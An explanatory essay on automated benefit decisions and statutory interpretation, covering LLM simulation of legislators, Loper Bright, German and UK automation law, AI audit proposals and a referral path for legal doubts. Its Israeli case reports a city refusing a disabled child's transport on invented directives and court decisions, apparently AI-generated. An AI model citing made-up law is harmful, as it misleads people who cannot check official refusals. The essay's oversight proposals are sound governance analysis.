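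One reply is that Lazar and Manuali mainly criticise models that would vote in place of citizens, and an official who decides the mother's case by hand doesn't hold a vote either. This reply is reasonable if the authority uses a simulation as one piece of evidence and takes responsibility for the decision. It is weak if the authority announces that the legislature "would have voted 208 to 192", because the authority is then claiming the support of a vote that never happened.

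A more practical problem is that predictions are less accurate for some groups than for others. The results described above were weaker for conservatives, non-graduates and parties at the political edges. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study that tested how well 39 models could reproduce answers to an American census survey. Depending on the model, accuracy was much lower for certain racial and income groups. A heating grant initiative matters most to voters on low incomes, so errors in predicting their choices would be especially damaging.

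Officials have biases too, and an authority could try to correct a model's errors by comparing its predictions with real answers from each group. Lazar and Manuali respond to a similar defence of AI summaries by arguing that different people's biases are likely to cancel out and that people can answer for their mistakes, while a single model can repeat one bias across far more cases. Correcting the model also requires a good survey of the groups it misjudges, and an authority that has such a survey may not need the model.

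A simulation can also mix past and present majorities. If the grant is ten years old, the training data of a model trained last year probably covers wage apps and later arguments over benefits, so its simulated legislators may answer with hindsight. A survey of today's voters also describes a different electorate. Kreutner and colleagues reduced the hindsight problem by choosing a main model whose training ended before the first vote they studied. That is much harder for a statute from the 1990s, because most of the available training text is newer. The authority could instead ask legislators about early paydays just before they vote, but then it would be better to ask them to amend the clause.

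The last objection would apply even to a perfect simulation. If it showed that every member would have agreed to raise the grant's income limit, the authority still couldn't apply the higher limit, because nobody enacted it. Inverse reward design can also mislead here, because it treats the stated goal as merely evidence of the true one. So Alice's robot may ignore her formula when there is good reason to, but officials must obey the statute.

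The objection is weaker when the enacted words allow two readings and the prediction only helps to choose between them. It has intermediate force when the law has a gap. If the clause doesn't specify which household gets the grant for a boy who alternates between his parents' homes, a prediction would supply a rule that the legislature never passed. Any official who decided the case would also have to supply one, and a good estimate of what legislators wanted may be a better guide than her own preference. But she should have to show that the text leaves the question open before she consults the prediction.

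### Predicting institutions instead

An authority could instead predict how the institutions that now apply the law would rule. This would use what some researchers call normative competence, an AI system's ability to learn which behaviour a community punishes, predict how its institutions will judge new cases, and adjust. They measure it by comparing the system's results with those of a system that already knows the community's rules, then averaging the difference across many possible communities. A smaller average difference means greater competence.

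Supporters of this approach propose new public bodies, such as panels or juries chosen under democratic rules, to publish standards and decide sample cases. A system facing an unclear case could then look up an answer, use a prediction of what the jury would decide, or ask people to rule, so it wouldn't have to learn everything in advance.

For the heating grant, the system would predict whether a court would count the mother's wages in March or April. That prediction can be right or wrong even if the legislators never had a view, and the authority can check it whenever a court rules. It can also change as the law changes. But courts may decide too few cases about a £200 grant to train or test the system, and judges disagree, as the Divisional Court and the Court of Appeal did about Danielle Johnson's wages. If every authority followed the predicted ruling and nobody appealed, courts would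 also have fewer chances to correct a wrong prediction.

The researchers measure competence, or how well a system predicts punishment, separately from compliance, because a system can predict punishment without obeying the law. They measure compliance by counting how often the system does what the community forbids, including when it goes unpunished. Measuring compliance matters in cases like Robodebt, where the Australian government kept averaging incomes long after a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method. A system that only predicted punishment might have learned that averaging was safe for the department, while a compliant system would have stopped using it.

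## Who settles the meaning: officials, courts and the legislature

An authority can predict how a court would read the heating grant, but the decision belongs to the court. Until a court rules, the authority's own reading determines every payment. If someone challenges that reading, the weight courts give it depends on the country, and in the United States the rule changed in 2024.

### From Chevron to Loper Bright

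For forty years, American courts often had to accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. The rule came from *Chevron* (1984), a case about whether a "stationary source" of air pollution could mean a whole plant rather than each device inside it. If Congress had directly settled the question, the court followed Congress. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the agency had held a different view a few years earlier.

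In later decisions, courts justified this by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency will carry out, it wants the agency to resolve it. Congress could intend this even if no member thought about the particular ambiguity.

The US Supreme Court rejected that presumption in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Family fishing businesses had challenged a rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. The statute let the agency require observers and named three groups that had to cover the cost, but it didn't mention Atlantic herring boats. Two appeals courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and sent the cases back without deciding whether the fishermen had to pay.

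Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which instructs courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He added that many ambiguities are accidents, that others arise because Congress couldn't answer a question, and that neither kind shows Congress wanted an agency to decide. Justice Kagan's dissent defended the presumption that Congress does want agencies to resolve ambiguities, and at least one congressional drafter would have agreed with her. "The last thing we want is for courts to decide what your law means," the drafter told Gluck and Bressman, in a passage that Bernstein and Rodríguez quote in *Working with Statutes* (2025).

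Agencies keep some influence, because courts may still learn from an agency's reading, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. Congress can also give an agency the power to define a term, or leave it room to decide by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave proper reasons. If the heating grant were an American federal law, the change would work roughly like this.

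| Situation | Under *Chevron* | Under *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| The clause says only "income in a month" | The court accepts whichever reading the authority chose | The court chooses the reading it considers best |
| The authority switches from money received to money earned | The court accepts the new reading | The court decides for itself, and the switch makes the authority's view less persuasive |
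| The clause adds "as the minister may define it" | The court accepts a reasonable definition | The court accepts a definition within the minister's powers if she gave proper reasons |

Under *Chevron*, a programmer who picked either reading of "income" was probably safe. Now a court can find that even a reasonable reading was unlawful from the day the program started. A dated record of why the authority chose its reading has therefore become more useful, because courts still respect views that were adopted early and held consistently.

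### How agency staff read statutes

Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed 39 civil servants and political appointees from 11 federal agencies about how they turn statutes into working policy. Most described treating the text as a limit and choosing among the readings it allowed by asking which would work and which suited the agency's long-standing mission, rather than searching for the best meaning. One official found it "very hard to say what would be the best interpretation" separately from policy.

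The statutory text did stop some plans. One political appointee arrived convinced that the agency could take a particular action, but found no justification for it in the statute or its history. Others started with a goal and looked for legal authority to pursue it. Staff at one agency noticed a statutory term that nobody had used for 40 years and asked what it might allow them to do.

Bernstein and Rodríguez describe agencies as custodians of their statutes, more loyal to those statutes than to the Congress that passed them or the current president. They think this work gives agencies a special competence that the Supreme Court wrongly denied in *Loper Bright*. Their interviews support a narrower claim, because the participants volunteered and probably described their work favourably, and someone can know how to make a statute work without knowing what it means. Still, the researchers asked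 mainly about experiences on particular projects rather than opinions, and people from very different agencies gave similar accounts.

If those accounts are typical, automation creates two risks. The first is that a contractor may define "income" when configuring the software without the definition being seen by anyone who has studied the statute. Only some of the people who work on a policy in these agencies study the statutory text, and the authority has to make sure that one of them sees the contractor's definition. The second risk is that officials who choose a reading because it is workable will tend to record that as their reason, while a court will look for the best reading of the statute.

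### A reading that works like a general rule

Software applies one reading of the law to every similar claim, including future ones, and staff may have no way to depart from it. The programmer has therefore, in effect, written a general rule.

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to invite public comment on rules, but it exempts interpretive rules, which only state what an agency thinks a statute already means. So whether the authority must consult the public about "income" depends partly on whether it uses its program to interpret the clause or to add to it.

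Citron objected that the programmers of Colorado's benefits software had made new rules without this procedure. Consultation also informs officials, because people affected by a decision often have local knowledge that officials lack, as Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. A payroll clerk who read the proposed definition of income, for example, might well have asked about bank holidays. The exemption for interpretive rules is easiest to defend when a claimant can persuade an official that the interpretation is wrong, but a payment program applies its interpretation whatever the claimant argues.

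But the authority can't calculate a grant without interpreting dozens of words, and consulting on each would take years. Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives the example of American regulators who recently took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction to the result. Consultation also can't make a wrong interpretation right, since a court will decide the question for itself. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court also stopped lower courts from demanding public comment on changed interpretations where the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require it.

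The authority could spend less by publishing every reading but consulting only on those that change what people receive. To identify these, it could run the rival versions on last year's claims, as it might when deciding whether to seek a ruling. It would probably need to consult on the meaning of "income" and "dependent child", but not on how to round pennies.

### Where the law limits automation

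Some countries restrict what an authority may leave to software. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as given in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits the automation and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Ludwigs and Velling date the section to 1 January 2017. An official has discretion when she may choose between lawful outcomes. She has a margin of assessment when the courts largely leave it to her to judge whether a case meets a vague standard, as with an examiner's marks. The rule on broadcasting fee notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, permits full automation with the same exclusions.

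German courts normally treat an unclear term as having one correct meaning, which they determine themselves. An official therefore has no legal choice about what "income in a month" means, however unsure she is. Section 35a would stop a program from deciding cases under a clause that said the authority "may" pay. It does not ban automating unclear law, though, so a program could still misread a clause that says the authority "shall" pay.

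German benefits and taxes have their own rules on automation. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that these rules allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. An early payday might be such a reason, but someone would have to notice it. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, combined section 35a with a duty to consider important facts that a person supplies and the automated process would miss. A mother who wrote "this was April's pay" on her form could rely on that duty, but the authority might accept her facts and still count the money in March.

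British law concentrates on what happens after the decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new Article 22C applies to significant decisions that use personal data and involve no meaningful human involvement. The authority must:

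- tell the person about the decision
- let her make representations
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest the result.

Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data. A heating grant that paid more to disabled children would need explicit consent or, more realistically, a basis in law and a substantial public interest.

Under draft guidance from the data protection regulator, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and should see all the relevant data. If a system evaluated alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system didn't select them. For the heating grant, those alternatives could include the other reading of "income". Spot checks don't satisfy the duty to offer human intervention, because the claimant must be able to ask for it herself.

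All four safeguards apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If an official is meaningfully involved before the decision, Article 22C doesn't apply, even if software did most of the work. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in automated decisions, notes that other review and transparency duties often still apply. But an authority has an incentive to describe brief human checks as meaningful. The minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a certain kind of involvement counts as meaningful.

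Even where Article 22C applies, it protects one person at a time. If the mother asks for a review, the reviewer may confirm that £2,200 reached her account in March, apply the authority's guidance and refuse the grant again. If he pays her instead, thousands of other families with the same payday still get nothing unless somebody changes the program. The ICO does tell organisations in its draft to monitor reviews, because frequent reversals may reveal a fault in the system.

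Israel's Supreme Court dealt with a cruder failure in March 2026. The city of Ramat Gan had refused school transport to a child with special needs, citing an education ministry directive and court decisions that didn't exist. It put more invented citations in its court filings, even after the child's parent had pointed out the problem. The court ordered the city to pay the parent 30,000 shekels.

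Justice Noam Solberg was especially worried about such letters to the public because most people can't check the citations in an official refusal, so they accept it and no court sees the case. Another judge, Gila Canfy-Steinitz, added that leaving a decision to an AI system may sometimes be an unlawful abdication of the authority's power. She thought a formal human check didn't solve this, and that competent people had to be involved from the design stage and examine the substance of what the system produced.

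These details come from NEWSru.co.il's *Верховный суд запретил государству делегировать ИИ принятие решений по обращениям граждан*. The headline describes a court ban on the state delegating such decisions to AI, but the judges' remarks, as the article reports them, don't amount to a ban. They also concern invented law, which anyone with access to a legal database can detect. A database search wouldn't catch a letter that quotes the heating grant clause accurately but misreads "income".

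### Dossiers, model changes and audits

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes three changes to administrative law to keep such systems under control.

Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it relies on to make rules or individual decisions. The dossier would describe the system's role, data, performance, known weaknesses and monitoring, name the officials responsible, and log every change. It would be part of the record that a court examines, and would be more detailed when the stakes are higher.

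After a "material" change to a model, the agency would update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. A change would be material if it significantly altered outcomes, the reasons behind them or which groups are affected.

Courts would also defer to audits instead of expertise. If an agency had tested and documented its system and independent auditors had confirmed this, a court would presume the technical parts of the agency's decisions were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Caputo would divide the auditing between units inside agencies, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the most important systems.

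Suppose the heating grant authority uses a language model to apply the clause, and the model counts money received. After an update, it starts counting money earned. The applicants include 1,000 households like the mother's, on £1,100 a month, and 1,000 like the neighbour's, on £1,600, all with the early payday.

| Grants paid over March and April | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
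| 1,000 households like the mother's | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 households like the neighbour's | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total cost | £400,000 | £400,000 |

An authority that only watched the two-month total would see no change. It would notice one if it compared results by income or ran the same test cases before and after the update. Both checks fit Caputo's criteria, but the test cases would reveal the change only if someone had thought to include an early payday.

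The authority would then owe the public at least a notice, but it is less clear whether it would owe more. Caputo describes his procedure as lighter than full public consultation, but he also argues that an agency whose model applies a new standard has in fact amended its rule and should follow the ordinary amendment process. If the old reading was only an interpretation that the authority adopted without consultation, *Perez* suggests that the authority can also change it without consultation.

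The trigger also responds only to changes, so it doesn't catch a first version that was wrong. A reading can change while the model stays the same, for example when someone edits the question the model is asked or connects "income" to a different column. Caputo's change log covers new data sources, but the authority would do better to record each reading, with the alternatives and the reasons for choosing it, and treat any change to that entry as material.

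Deference to audits wouldn't settle what "income" means. An audit could show that the program identifies the month of work correctly in 99% of cases, and a court might reasonably accept that finding. After *Loper Bright*, the court would still have to decide whether the month of work is what matters. Judges may mistake the program's reading of "income" for a technical detail, particularly if it appears only in a long report on model performance.

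Caputo accepts that his scheme could become another layer of paperwork. He expects agencies to reuse audits across many decisions, so that the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the systems it covers, and he concedes that the proposal fails otherwise. Reusing audits seems plausible for tests of accuracy but less so for questions of meaning, because an audit of how a model interprets "income" doesn't show how it interprets "dependent child".

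### A referral path

None of these laws or proposals provides a way to refer a doubt about the law's meaning, when a claim raises one, to someone who can settle it for everyone. A workable procedure for the heating grant could have six steps.

1. **Detect the doubt.** Before launch, the authority runs rival encodings on old claims and asks lawyers, claimants and payroll staff about the clause. Afterwards it looks for patterns in appeals and reversed decisions. It sends missing payslips to a caseworker, because they raise a question of fact, and sends the meaning of "income" to a named legal official.

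2. **Hold or pay provisionally.** The official chooses one provisional reading for everyone, weighing the cost of each mistake. If she chooses money earned, the mother gets £200 for March and the neighbour gets nothing for April. The authority needs a legal power to pay on this basis, and a limit on recovering the money later. Dutch parents who received childcare benefit in advance learned how much harm recovery can do.

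3. **Record the reading and the reasons.** A short public entry gives the clause, both readings, the evidence for each, the official's name and the date. The software attaches the entry's number to each claim whose result depends on it, and the decision letter mentions the doubt.

4. **Obtain a ruling.** If the statute lets the minister define income, she makes a regulation. Otherwise the question goes to a tribunal or court. American federal courts decide only concrete disputes, so the authority needs a claimant who has lost something. The mother has no reason to sue after being paid, but the neighbour does, and the authority could pay for her lawyer.

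5. **Reopen past cases.** If the court chooses money received, the authority searches for the entry's number and corrects every affected claim, including those of people who never complained. With 1,000 mothers and 400 neighbours, it owes the neighbours £80,000 and has overpaid the mothers £200,000, which it writes off if the law allows.

6. **Report to the legislature.** Once a year, the authority lists its open questions, the provisional readings, the number of people affected and the cost of each alternative, with a draft amendment where one would help.

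The tag on each claim would also help a court choose a remedy. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision made by a faulty system could leave millions of people waiting for new ones. A judge who knew which 1,400 households' decisions depended on one reading could order the authority to redo only those decisions.

### Delay, rubber stamps and silence

A test case can take years. The mother wouldn't have to wait for it, because she has a provisional payment and British law requires the authority to answer her request for a review within a month, or three if the case is complex. But a provisional reading that suits the authority may become permanent because nobody there wants to risk losing in court, much as Robodebt's averaging continued for years without a court ruling. So the path needs a deadline that the authority doesn't control. For example, the provisional reading could expire after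 12 months unless the authority has started a test case or the minister has publicly renewed the reading. Someone would still have to decide what happens to payments if it expires, and stopping them would punish the families.

Officials may also approve whatever the software proposes. Caputo suggests tracking how quickly they approve cases and how often they overrule the system, and requiring written reasons in the most serious cases. Overrule rates can mislead, because an official who never reads the file and one whose files contain no mistakes both have a rate of zero. Planting wrongly decided claims in their queues would tell them apart. If an official catches only four of 20 planted claims, her review is catching few of the errors. Some of the planted decisions should get the facts right but misread the law, because an official trained to check payslips may be good at spotting factual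 errors but very bad at spotting misreadings. She also needs a button for referring questions of meaning, because otherwise she can only approve or refuse.

The legislature may do nothing with the report. Caputo imagines AI tools that would tell interested members when an agency adopts a new reading of a term, so they wouldn't have to wait years to learn of it from a lawsuit. He admits that this won't help if they prefer to blame the agency for unpopular results. Legislators who left "income" open to get the bill passed have a further reason to ignore the question. Their silence is weak evidence that they approve of the provisional reading, and the authority shouldn't cite it as approval. For a ballot measure, the legislature may not have the power to act. In California, it generally can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative without their approval, unless the measure allows it.

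So the path can't depend on step six. If the legislature stays silent, a court's ruling stands, and until a court rules, the provisional reading continues under the authority's name. A legislature that wanted more control could, when it passes the grant, require the minister to define within six months any term that the authority reports as disputed, and reserve the right to reject her definition. That would move the choice from a programmer to a politician whom voters can remove, though the minister might still choose money received because it costs less.
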